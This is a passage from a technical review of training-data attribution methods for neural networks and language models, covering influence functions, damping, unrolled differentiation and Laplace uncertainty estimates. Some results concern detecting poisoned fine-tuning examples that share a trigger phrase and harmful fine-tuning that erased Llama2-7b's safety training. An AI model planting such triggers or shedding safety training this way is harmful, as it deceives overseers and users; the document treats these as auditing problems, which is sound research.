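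These observations depend on people reading the top passages and finding them relevant. The researchers usually left out passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, but they did not know whether such passages were errors. They also studied pretrained models, although many of the replies came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the EKFAC method to models that have been both pretrained and fine-tuned.

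In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested relevance with controlled pretraining. They removed every sentence their filters could find with a given property, such as a grammatical construction or a pair of names linked by a fact, and trained small models with and without those sentences. For each test question that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, they counted how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property.

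On the largest text collection, the best influence method reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", about 50% for two other constructions, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". It reached at most 35% for facts. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact named only one of the fact's two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both. Keyword search found reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on most other properties.

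So the top-ranked text is relevant more often than chance would explain, but often only indirectly. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite Ruis and colleagues, who studied models with 7 and 35 billion weights and found documents supporting a fact among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. One of Sindlinger and colleagues' own results fits the trend towards abstraction. For reflexives, models trained on more text drew more on related constructions and less on exact matches.

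The word-order result is harder to confirm. In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) measured influence directly, without estimating curvature or assuming an optimum. They fine-tuned Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion weights, on one invented statement at a time and recorded how the probabilities of other statements changed. Shared words mattered much more than shared meaning, as in the smaller models that Grosse and colleagues studied in 2023. But learning that A belongs to B did not help the model tell that statement from its reverse, whereas Grosse and colleagues' influence estimates had dropped almost to zero for reversed phrases. Matelsky and colleagues averaged over every token of a statement, while Grosse and colleagues scored only the answer that follows a prompt.

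### A simpler method that usually did better

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b with LoRA, then tested how well different methods identified the training examples that led to a given answer. They compared two influence methods, LiSSA and a faster approximation called DataInf, along with a plain comparison of gradients. Their baseline, representation similarity, ranks training examples by how closely the model's internal activations at the last token of each example match those at the last token of the test case.

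There were three tasks. One was to find harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, given a harmful answer. Another was to match a test case to training examples of the same class, using emotions, ways of transforming a sentence, or types of arithmetic problem. The last was to find poisoned examples containing the same trigger phrase as the test prompt. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was of the expected kind for Llama2-7b, in per cent:

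| Task | Random choice | Gradient comparison | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of data | 50 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 25% | 25 | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 8% | 8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions | 20 | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence transformations | 10 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
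| Arithmetic | 10 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Poisoned examples, one trigger | – | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Poisoned examples, five triggers | – | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

Results on Mistral-7b were similar, although the influence methods scored 10% to 21% with 8% harmful data. Representation similarity also found fewer of the harmful examples than the table suggests. With 8% harmful data, its top 20 contained only about half of the 20 harmful examples on Llama2-7b and 16% of them on Mistral-7b. The influence methods found 10% to 14%.

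Two of the Llama2-7b scores at 8% are far below what random choice would achieve. Random errors alone would not cause that, so something must have consistently pushed harmless examples to the top. A few examples with very large gradients may have headed almost every list. Sindlinger and colleagues rescale all gradients to the same length to prevent this.

### Expected category or actual effect

These scores measure whether an example belongs to the expected category, not whether removing it would change the model. The model might have learned little about anger from a sentence labelled "angry", and might have learned the boundary between anger and sadness from a sad one. Removing an example of the right kind may also make no difference if 19 similar ones remain.

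The objection is weaker for harmful data. Llama2-7b complied with 0.5% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, and with 90% after fine-tuning on the mixture of harmless and harmful examples. The harmful examples as a group therefore caused the behaviour, and a useful method should have ranked at least some of them highly.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on only the examples each method had selected. Examples chosen by representation similarity gave better results for emotions and sentence transformations, and all methods did equally well for arithmetic. This shows which examples teach a task well, but a balanced selection from every class would probably do so too, regardless of which examples had shaped the original model.

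The baseline, representation similarity, did poorly in every setting of a later test with known sources, the opposite of its earlier result. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-weight model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so it could have learned each fact only from the documents stating it. With one document per fact, EKFAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, 45% of its top 50 were correct.

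The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Yu and colleagues worded their questions unlike any training document, while Li and colleagues' test cases closely resembled training examples of the same class. Similar activations are good evidence that two texts are of the same kind. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which uses similarity to link outputs to training data, states that it makes no claim about causes.

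### Does damping turn the inverse into a constant?

Li and colleagues noticed that LiSSA scored almost the same as a plain comparison of gradients. They explain this with a theorem that if the Hessian has low rank (most directions have no curvature), its damped inverse is close to 1/λ in every direction, where λ is the damping. Multiplying every gradient by the same constant would leave the ranking unchanged.

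The exact result is easy to check. Along a direction with curvature h, the damped inverse is 1/(h + λ), which differs from 1/λ by

1/λ − 1/(h + λ) = h / (λ(h + λ))

The theorem puts the difference at about h/λ² for the steepest direction. With λ = 0.1, the two-weight example gives:

| Direction | Curvature h | Constant 1/λ | Damped inverse | Exact difference | h/λ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, b | 0.01 | 10 | 9.09 | 0.91 | 1 |
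| Steep, a | 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 9.99 | 10,000 |

The approximation is reasonable for b but fails for a, where the true inverse is a thousandth of the constant. The proof expands the inverse as a series and keeps only the first terms. The series converges only if every curvature is smaller than λ, which low rank does not guarantee.

The steep directions still matter when the Gauss-Newton matrix has low rank. If the curvature along some direction is zero, a small step that way changes none of the model's predictions on the training data, so no training example's loss has a slope along it. The training gradients therefore lie entirely within the directions that have curvature, the only ones where the inverse can differ from 1/λ.

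Li and colleagues say they used the same damping, λ, as Grosse and colleagues, who set it to a tenth of the average curvature. The average curvature is therefore 10λ, and at least one direction must have a curvature that large. Along that direction the damped inverse is at most 1/(11λ), less than a tenth of the supposed constant, 1/λ. Li and colleagues illustrated the theorem with simulated random matrices, not curvatures measured in a language model.

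A better explanation is that they calculated the inverse with only ten LiSSA corrections, although LiSSA can need thousands. In the two-weight example, ten corrections of size 0.01 multiply the b part of a gradient by 11 and the a part by 1. The exact inverse would multiply the b part by 10,000 times as much as the a part.

DataInf inverts the curvature of each example separately and then averages the inverses, when it should average first. Suppose one example in 100 has a curvature of 100 along some direction and the rest have none. The average curvature is 1, so with λ = 0.1 the correct inverse is 0.91. Averaging the separate inverses gives 9.9, close to 1/λ, which is 10.

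### How much non-convergence explains

Li and colleagues tracked each method's accuracy and the model's weights during fine-tuning. Representation similarity stayed accurate throughout, but the influence scores were unstable and often poor. DataInf's accuracy rose and fell with that of the plain gradient comparison. The weights kept moving further from their starting values after the training and validation losses levelled off.

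The moving weights are good evidence that the runs had not settled at a point. Slow movement along flat directions, as in the two-weight run, would produce the same pattern. But several results suggest that this was not the main cause of the poor scores.

The plain comparison of gradients did as badly as the influence methods, or worse, in most tests on Llama2-7b. It estimates the effect of one more training step on an example, which makes sense whether or not the model is at a minimum, so non-convergence cannot have invalidated its derivation. With the same training procedure, accuracy was 98% on arithmetic and 14% to 39% on sentence transformations. Non-convergence could explain that gap only if the two runs differed greatly in how close they came to a minimum.

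Rankings can also disagree at an exact optimum. Three of the four original researchers tested this in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), using a linear classifier with a weight penalty, whose loss has a single minimum. They trained it to that minimum and ranked the examples in two ways: by the effect of one gradient step on each example, and by the effect that the inverse Hessian predicts. The two rankings were nearly unrelated. They conclude that methods often disagree because they estimate different quantities, and that approximation error is only part of the problem.

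Yu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they improved the scores without changing the weights. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the model becomes confident. If p is the probability of the correct token, then

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the negative log-odds is −log[p/(1 − p)]. At p = 0.99, the token that states a fact contributes only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient. Less predictable but irrelevant words can easily outweigh it.

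In one test with 50 documents per fact and many misleading ones, the plain gradient comparison found 1% of the right documents. Switching to the log-odds gradient raised this to 35%, and also scoring each document by only its ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 100%. The plain comparison did poorly here because the model had learned the facts too well. Longer training would have increased p and further weakened the cross-entropy signal.

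Li and colleagues' remaining explanation is that changes in weights need not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama2-7b on harmless or on harmful data moved the weights by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data destroyed its safety training. However, an influence estimate multiplies the change in weights by the gradient of the behaviour, so it depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. Direction matters in the two-weight loss, where moving from the minimum along a raises the loss 10,000 times as much as moving the same distance along b.

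Nobody seems to have repeated the three tasks on models trained to a stationary point, so we don't know exactly how much non-convergence contributed to the results. It is still a good reason not to treat the scores as predictions of what retraining would do, but it doesn't explain well why influence functions picked harmless examples in more than 99% of cases.

### Removing the data and training again

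Yu and colleagues also ran the test that the category scores leave out. On an existing collection of facts, they removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model with eight random seeds, and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. The table gives the fall at the largest number of removals:

| Method | Standard scores | With log-odds and top tokens |
|---|---|---|
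| Plain gradient comparison | 7% | 23% |
| EKFAC | 30% | 46% |

With standard scores, removing the documents EKFAC chose did four times as much damage as removing those chosen by the gradient comparison. The inverse therefore did much more than multiply by a constant. The result also shows that influence rankings can identify groups of documents that matter in real retraining, even though the model had not been trained to an exact minimum.

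A study of grammar, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), found something similar. In it, Dai, Zhou and colleagues looked for sentences that help a model learn a construction without containing it. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, removing the most influential of these lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random, across 15 constructions. Retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours, which explains why such checks are rare.

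Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models fine-tuned with LoRA. Rankings from gradients and from internal activations agreed little, and the level of agreement depended on the task. This pattern was stable across models, so a larger model is unlikely to remove the disagreement. The result matters to auditors who lack the compute to retrain and are considering representation similarity as a substitute.

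### Choosing examples for activation steering

A newer use of influence functions requires no assumption about how the model was trained. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations as it generates text. Developers collect texts with and without some quality, such as toxicity, and fit a map that moves the activations of one group towards those of the other. Existing methods usually give every text the same weight.

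In *Steering by Influence* (October 2026), Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan give more weight to texts with higher influence on a given quality. They measure this as influence on the difference in log-probability between a completion that shows the quality and one that does not. EKFAC splits the influence score by layer, so each layer gets its own weighting. They estimate the curvature from only 100 extracts of Wikipedia articles.

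They added these weights to two existing methods, Act and LinEAS, and tried to make two small models less toxic. A language model judged the outputs, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, showed how much general ability remained:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B: toxic outputs | Gemma-2-2B: MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B: toxic outputs | Llama-3.2-3B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.4% | 55.0% | 26.8% | 56.2% |
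| LinEAS, equal weights | 9.5% | 52.0% | 10.1% | 55.4% |
| LinEAS, influence weights | 1.8% | 52.0% | 5.2% | 55.4% |
| Act, equal weights | 8.3% | 52.4% | 25.7% | 51.7% |
| Act, influence weights | 3.1% | 43.8% | 17.7% | 27.6% |

With LinEAS, influence weights cut toxicity substantially with no extra loss in MMLU score. With Act, the Llama model's MMLU score fell almost to the 25% that guessing would give. Results were also mixed for steering models towards everyday objects, such as balloons. With influence-weighted Act, the Llama model mentioned the object in 2.9% of outputs, compared with 25.1% with equal weights and 3.5% without steering, and its text became nearly gibberish.

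Dixon and colleagues credit the curvature for the gains, but they compared influence weights only with equal weights. Weighting the texts by the similarity of their activations might have worked just as well. The rankings by influence and by activation similarity had a correlation of 0.32 across texts, so the two scores carry different information, but this does not show that the difference improves steering.

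The PBRF is better suited to steering a model than to explaining how training produced its behaviour. A developer who wants to reduce toxicity without harming other abilities needs examples that change one behaviour while leaving other predictions alone. The PBRF measures this no matter how early training stopped. If the ranking is poor, the developer can see the problem in the steered model's outputs and go back to weighting the examples equally.

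## Data attribution that follows the training run

Unrolled differentiation estimates how a training run would have ended if one training example had counted less. It treats the whole run, from the starting weights to the final ones, as one calculation and differentiates it with respect to how much that example counts. Influence functions use only the finished model and assume that training reached a minimum, but unrolled differentiation works even if the run stopped elsewhere.

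### One example's effect, step by step

Suppose that one example, with loss ℓ, loses a share ε of the training loss L, as in the derivation of the influence formula. Gradient descent with step size η then updates the weights by

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η[∇L(wₖ) − ε∇ℓ(wₖ)]

Let rₖ be the derivative of the weights at step k with respect to ε. Differentiating the update at ε = 0 gives

rₖ₊₁ = (I − ηHₖ) rₖ + η∇ℓ(wₖ)

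where Hₖ is the Hessian of the training loss at that step. The last term is the example's new effect. The term before it passes on the effect from all earlier steps, scaled by the factor I − ηHₖ. An effect that enters early therefore reaches the final weights multiplied by the factors of every later step. Removing the example changes the final weights by about r/N, where r is the value at the last step and N is the number of training examples. Nothing in this calculation sets a gradient to zero or inverts a matrix.

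In the two-weight example, with 1,000 steps of size 0.01, the factor for the flat weight b is 0.9999. An effect from the first step still has 90% of its size at the end. If the example's gradient along b stayed constant, the run would multiply it by

0.01 × (1 + 0.9999 + 0.9999² + … + 0.9999⁹⁹⁹) = 9.52

The influence function divides by the curvature of 0.01, which means multiplying by 100. The sum would reach 100 only if training never ended.

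For the steep weight a, the factor is 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0, so each step erases the effect of all earlier steps. Only the last step counts, and it multiplies the gradient by 0.01. The influence function also gives 0.01, so the two methods agree along a, but they differ tenfold along b.

Unrolling also works when the curvature is slightly negative. If the curvature of b were −0.01, the influence function would multiply the gradient by −100 and get the direction wrong, while the training run would multiply it by 10.5. Unrolling is harder over long runs. A curvature of −0.1 multiplies an early effect by 1.001 at each step, which enlarges it 2.7-fold over 1,000 steps and about 22,000-fold over 10,000. If the run is that sensitive, a derivative is a poor predictor of the effect of removing a whole example.

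### Forwards or backwards

There are two ways to compute the sum. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* uses the recursion above, which runs forwards alongside training. The recursion needs only the current weights and the current r, so its memory use does not grow with the length of the run, but it requires a separate pass for each training example or group of examples.

The other method starts from a behaviour and carries its gradient back through the factors, collecting each training example's contribution along the way. One backward pass covers the whole training set, but only for that behaviour. An auditor would use this method to trace a suspicious answer back to training examples, and the forward method to see what a suspicious document changed.

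The backward pass needs the weights from every training step, in reverse order. For a model with a billion weights at two bytes each, storing the weights from 1,000 steps would take two terabytes, and the optimiser's running estimates would take more. Bae and colleagues, who proposed a less demanding approximation in a 2024 paper, report that the largest model previously unrolled exactly had 300,000 weights.

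### Cutting the run into segments

Their approximation, SOURCE, replaces thousands of steps with a few segments:

1. Save several checkpoints and divide the run into segments, such as early, middle and late training.
2. Within each segment, average the gradients, the learning rate and the Gauss-Newton matrix, and treat them as constant. The matrix comes from EKFAC, the same shortcut that large-scale influence functions use.
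3. In a direction with curvature σ, the factors of a segment with K steps multiply to (1 − ησ)ᴷ, or about exp(−ηKσ). This is the share of any earlier effect that survives the segment.
4. The effects that enter during the segment add up to the average gradient times (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ.
5. Multiply each segment's contribution by the surviving shares of all later segments, then add up the results.

SOURCE's main weakness is that it treats the curvature as constant within each segment. Bae and colleagues warn that the curvature may change drastically while a large transformer is pretraining, and the curvature measured in OLMo-2 7B kept rising until the end. Using more segments helps but takes more compute. The exponential in the third step can also fail at the edge of stability, where ησ is about 2. The true factor there is −1, so an effect changes sign at every step without shrinking, but SOURCE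 treats it as gone.

### What damping stands for

The multiplier (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ is close to 1/σ in steep directions, where the run had time to settle. In flat directions it is close to ηK, the total distance that a constant slope of 1 would have moved the weight. A damped influence function multiplies by 1/(σ + λ) instead. With λ = 1/(ηK), it has the same two limits and is at most 23% below the first multiplier in between.

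Damping therefore need not be an arbitrary constant that makes a matrix invertible. It can represent the length of the training run, just as early stopping can stand in for a weight penalty of the same strength. For the flat weight b, the multipliers are:

| Steps of size 0.01 | The run itself | Damping of 1/(ηK) | No damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.52 | 9.09 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 63.2 | 50.0 | 100 |
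| 100,000 | 100.0 | 90.9 | 100 |

The relation also converts a given amount of damping into a number of training steps. Grosse and colleagues' rule for language models sets damping to a tenth of the average curvature, which would be 5.0 here and correspond to a run of only 20 steps. Damping of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to ten billion steps.

The matching damping also depends on the optimiser. Momentum of 0.9 multiplies each gradient's total effect by about ten, so the matching damping is a tenth as large. For AdamW, Bae and colleagues' derivation multiplies 1/(ηK) by Adam's divisor for each weight, so a single constant for all weights does not match an AdamW run.

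Damping alone still leaves one difference, because influence functions use the example's gradient at the final weights and SOURCE averages it over the run. The two training examples from the earlier test of influence functions show how much this matters. One has its lowest loss at b = 2 and the other at b = 0.5:

| Change in b after removing the example | Example at b = 2 | Example at b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
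| Repeating the 1,000 steps without it | −0.000999 | +0.000429 |
| Exact unrolling | −0.000998 | +0.000429 |
| SOURCE with one segment | −0.000998 | +0.000430 |
| Influence function, damping of 0.1 | −0.000996 | +0.000368 |
| Influence function, no damping | −0.0110 | +0.0040 |

The damped influence function is 14% too low for the example at 0.5, mainly because that example's gradient shrank during training. The gradient grew for the example at 2, which happens to cancel the error in the multiplier. The underestimate could be much larger for a document that a model learned early, because its gradient has since shrunk to almost nothing.

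### Effects that later training erases

The surviving shares let SOURCE handle a model trained in several stages. For example, suppose the two-weight model goes through 1,000 steps of pretraining and 100 steps of fine-tuning, with the same curvatures and step size. After fine-tuning, exp(−0.01 × 100 × 0.01), or 99%, of a pretraining example's effect on b remains, while its effect on a is gone after one step.

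An influence function calculated on the pooled data would divide by the curvature as usual and show an effect that fine-tuning had already erased. Whether a pretraining document still matters therefore depends on how sharply the fine-tuning loss curves in the direction that document moved the weights.

### How well SOURCE predicts retraining

Bae and colleagues judged SOURCE by the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results of retraining on random subsets of the data. They used 100 subsets, each usually containing half of the data. The result was the margin of the correct class for classifiers, the absolute error for regression and the loss for language models. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets perfectly, and 0 means its ranking had no correlation with the actual one.

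The retraining took from 500 runs for each text task to 10,000 for each regression task. The smallest model had 560,000 weights, and the largest, GPT-2, had 120 million.

These are the scores for a multilayer perceptron that had trained for 20 epochs on part of FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images:

| Method | Using one trained model | Using ten |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE, three segments | 0.46 | 0.53 |
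| SOURCE, cheaper version | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Influence functions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Representation similarity | 0.03 | 0.04 |

TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections and then applies a formula like the one for influence functions. TracIn multiplies the example's gradient by the behaviour's gradient at several checkpoints and adds up the results. The version of Hydra in this test is unrolled differentiation with every curvature set to zero, so no effect fades. In the two-weight example, Hydra would multiply the gradient by 10 in both directions. This factor is nearly right for b but a thousand times too large for a, which probably explains why Hydra did so much worse than SOURCE.

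Bae and colleagues designed two further tests to be hard for influence functions. In the first, they corrupted 30% of the targets in FashionMNIST and in a data set on concrete strength, then trained for only three epochs. SOURCE did best on both data sets. Influence functions did worse than TracIn on both, although they had beaten it in the earlier experiments. This may be because ηKσ is small in most directions in a very short run, so the correct multiplier is nearly the same everywhere, as TracIn assumes.

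The second test used models trained in two stages. One network learned digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then digits rotated by 30 degrees. Another learned from photographs, cartoons and sketches, then from paintings. Each method predicted how removing first-stage data would change the final model's behaviour on second-stage images. Influence functions and TRAK had to treat both stages as one data set, and SOURCE again did best. Across these harder settings, SOURCE using one trained model usually beat the other methods using ten.

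Bae and colleagues also tested linear regression and logistic regression after three epochs. Linear models have no competing minima, so these tests are the clearest evidence that non-convergence itself harms influence functions. SOURCE scored higher than influence functions at every subset size, though its lead shrank as training continued. When the researchers computed the exact optimum, influence functions predicted the effect of retraining well, even when only one example was removed.

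SOURCE's lead may not come entirely from following the training run. The influence functions in these comparisons used damping of only 10⁻⁸, which amounts to assuming almost endless training. Wang and colleagues later gave influence functions the damping that SOURCE implies, and found that a more accurate inverse improved both methods in most settings. SOURCE also lost its lead on one task, with ResNet-9, when all the methods averaged over ten models.

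With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much compute as influence functions. A version that averages the weights within each segment first needs less, because its compute depends on the number of segments, here two or three. An outside auditor faces a bigger obstacle, because SOURCE also needs checkpoints saved during training, the learning rates and the number of steps, and developers who release a model often publish only the final weights.

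### When the run and the influence formula agree

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* works out when unrolled differentiation and influence functions give the same answer. Because training is random, the paper treats a data set as producing a distribution of models, and removing an example changes that distribution.

Removing a training example can make a model's predictions vary more between training runs without changing their average much. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary far more from run to run. An auditor who measured only average effects could overlook an example whose removal makes a model's behaviour less predictable.

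The main theorem concerns r, the effect that unrolling tracks. If stochastic gradient descent converges to a local minimum, r converges to the influence function plus a leftover part in directions with no curvature. The loss does not have to be convex or have only one minimum, which makes the theorem much more general than the usual derivation. But training that stops early, or has no minimum to reach, can break its conditions:

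| Condition | Real or stopped runs |
|---|---|
| The step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares do not | Any run that ends has a finite total. In the two-weight run it is 10. |
| The weights and r stay bounded | With cross-entropy on separable data, the weights can grow for ever. |
| The run approaches a local minimum and not a saddle point | Cai and colleagues found negative curvature throughout pretraining. Near a saddle point, r grows without limit. |
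| The example's loss has no slope in completely flat directions | If it has one, every step adds to the effect and nothing shrinks it. |
| Curvatures that are not zero stay above some positive value | The two-weight loss meets this condition, but b still needs tens of thousands of steps. |

SOURCE's multiplier gives the rate of convergence that the theorem lacks. It comes within 1% of the influence function once ηKσ exceeds about 4.6, which takes 46,000 steps for b and five for a. An auditor who knows the learning-rate schedule can divide 4.6 by the sum of the step sizes to get a curvature threshold. The influence formula is reasonable in directions with curvature above this threshold and overstates effects in directions with curvature far below it. This rule assumes plain gradient descent and constant curvature, so it is only a rough guide for a language model.

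An experiment with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete supports the theorem. The correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 90% during training, and smaller steps brought the predictions closer together. The leftover part in flat directions hardly mattered, because moving the weights in those directions barely changed the measured predictions. The methods agreed only late in training, so the result supports using influence functions after a long run but not a short one.

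A second theorem replaces the training run with the assumption that the final weights follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which weights with lower loss are exponentially more likely. As the temperature falls to zero, influence functions become the best small shift from the old distribution to the new one. At zero temperature, however, all the probability lies at the lowest possible loss, so this justification assumes even more about where training ended than the usual one does.

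### Exact unrolling of larger models

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) applied exact unrolling to much larger networks. The method reloads the state of training before the last step, records how much each example in that batch contributed, carries the gradient back through the step, and repeats this to the beginning of the run. The state includes Adam's running estimates, so the derivative accounts for the optimiser actually used. The method stores only a few states, growing in number with the logarithm of the number of steps, and recomputes the rest. One backward pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

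The method estimates how removing data would have changed one particular training run. The retrained models start from the same weights and see the data in the same order as the original, so any difference comes from the removed data. This suits an investigator who wants to know whether a particular model would still have caused some harm if it hadn't been trained on a particular source. A developer choosing data for the next model cares more about the average over many possible runs, which the method can estimate by repeating the calculation with different seeds.

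When a random 1% of the training data was removed, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for a ResNet-9, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, MAGIC scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, not just their order.

These scores are not directly comparable with SOURCE's 0.46. Bae and colleagues removed half the data and averaged over seeds, while Ilyas and Engstrom removed far less and held the seed fixed. MAGIC's score fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because a derivative taken at the full data set becomes less accurate further away from it. The fixed seed also put the other methods at a disadvantage, since they are not designed to capture the chance effects of one data order. Bergson's software documentation, *SOURCE (Approximate Unrolling)*, ranks SOURCE as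 somewhat more accurate than influence functions at a single checkpoint and somewhat less accurate than MAGIC.

Exact unrolling does not need a minimum, but it does need training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in how much an example counts causes only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point is often enough. The method then cannot attribute anything to the data used in those first steps.

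Gemma-2B appears to be the largest model on which anyone has used exact unrolling, but the run trained only a LoRA adapter. Ilyas and Engstrom also fine-tuned GPT-2, with 125 million weights. In both cases they unrolled only the fine-tuning, so the results do not show whether the method would work on language model pretraining, where runs are far longer and small effects have more time to grow.

The other limit is that each behaviour needs its own backward pass. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the number of passes by using the fact that one pass can measure any weighted combination of behaviours. Their method SPELL chooses informative combinations and estimates the individual results from them, with the help of one forward pass for each backward pass. They tested it on 500 behaviours at a time, again removing 1% of the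 data:

| Backward passes | ResNet-9, 10 million weights | Language model, 92 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (exact) | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

Using a tenth of the passes loses more than half of the score. Chen and colleagues attributed the language model's behaviour only to its fine-tuning data, 2,048 short passages from children's stories.

For now, exact unrolling is best suited to investigating a few important behaviours of a fine-tuned model. The investigator needs the starting weights, the random seeds, the order of the data and the exact optimiser settings. A developer can easily save all of these during training, but nobody can recover them from the final weights.

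## Laplace approximations of uncertainty

A Laplace approximation estimates how far a model's weights could vary and still fit the training data. If weights that fit about equally well give different answers to a question, the data don't determine which is right, and users should not trust the model's confidence in its answer.

Developers want uncertainty estimates for two main reasons. The first is to flag unfamiliar inputs. Training normally produces a single setting of the weights, and Antorán Cabiscol (2024) warns in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* that the resulting systems can act erratically in situations their training data barely covered. The second is to identify inflated scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. A language model trained to raise its score tends to find answers that the reward model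 overrates, often answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Error bars would give developers grounds to discount those scores.

### From the loss to a bell curve

Suppose the loss on each example is a negative log probability, as cross-entropy is. Bayes' theorem combines the losses on all N examples with a prior, which describes how plausible each setting of the weights was before training. The result is the posterior, a distribution over the weights given the data. The usual prior is a bell curve centred on zero. This prior acts like a weight penalty of ½τ‖w‖², where its strength τ is one over its variance.

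1. The posterior is proportional to exp(−E(w)), where E(w) = N·L(w) + ½τ‖w‖².
2. Near the trained weights wₛ, the Taylor expansion gives E(wₛ + δ) ≈ E(wₛ) + Gᵀδ + ½δᵀAδ. Here G is the gradient of E, and A = NH + τI is its Hessian.
3. If wₛ is a minimum of E, then G = 0. **The derivation drops the gradient at this line.**
4. The remaining factor, exp(−½δᵀAδ), is a bell curve centred on wₛ with covariance A⁻¹, provided that every curvature in A is positive.

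The documentation of *laplax* (2025), a software library for these approximations, justifies the third line by the "assumed local optimality" of the weights. Practitioners usually satisfy the condition in the fourth line by using the Gauss-Newton matrix as H. Dividing A by N gives H + (τ/N)I, so the prior has the same effect as damping of τ/N.

Keeping the gradient term in the Laplace approximation would move its centre by one Newton step. *Laplacian Autoencoders for Learning Stochastic Representations* (2022) shows that the width would stay the same.

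Take the two-weight run that stopped at (0, 0.905), and suppose that its loss is an average over 10,000 data points, with a prior weak enough to ignore. Multiplying the curvatures by 10,000 gives 1,000,000 for a and 100 for b, and the standard deviation is one over the square root of each:

| | Steep weight a | Flat weight b |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Centre, gradient dropped | 0 | 0.905 |
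| Centre, gradient kept | 0 | 0 |
| Error in the centre, in standard deviations | 0 | 9 |

The approximation is exact for a. For b, it has the right width but puts almost no probability on the weights that fit the data best.

### Why the width survives and the centre does not

A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so measuring the curvature at the weights where training stopped gives the Gaussian the same width as measuring it at the minimum. But the correct centre depends on the slope at those weights, which the derivation drops.

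With more data, the bell curve narrows while the stopped weight stays where it is, so the error in the centre grows relative to the width. With 100 data points, b would have a standard deviation of 1 and the centre would be off by 0.9 standard deviations. With a million, the centre would be off by 90 standard deviations.

In a real network the width can also be wrong, because curvature varies with the weights. For the earlier one-weight classifier, whose loss keeps falling as w grows, 10,000 identical examples and a negligible prior give a standard deviation of 0.12 if training stops at w = 5 and 1.5 if it stops at w = 10.

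Correcting the centre with a Newton step is risky in a network. *Laplacian Autoencoders* points out that the Taylor expansion is accurate near the trained weights, while the shifted Gaussian draws its samples elsewhere. *Expectation Propagation performs a smoothed gradient descent* (2016) shows that repeatedly expanding the loss at the new centre and taking another step is Newton's method, and that it converges to the ordinary Laplace approximation, so correcting the centre properly means finishing the training.

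### Error bars from a linearised network

To get error bars on a network's answers, developers could draw weights from the bell curve and run the network with each draw, but this often works badly. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the result as severe underfitting. The bell curve can be wide in directions where the real loss rises within a short distance, so many of the sampled networks fit the data poorly.

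Linearised Laplace avoids this by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the trained weights:

f(w, x) ≈ f(wₛ, x) + J(x)(w − wₛ)

J(x) measures how the output for input x changes with each weight. The prediction is still the network's output, f(wₛ, x), and its variance is J(x)A⁻¹J(x)ᵀ. The variance is large if the prediction depends strongly on directions in weight space that the data left uncertain. Since the Gauss-Newton matrix is the exact Hessian of the linearised model's loss, the variance and the predictions then come from the same model.

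The second output of the two-weight model is 0.1b, and its target is zero. At the weights where training stopped, this output is 0.0905, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The standard deviation covers uncertainty due to limited data but not the error due to unfinished training.

### Model evidence and the choice of prior

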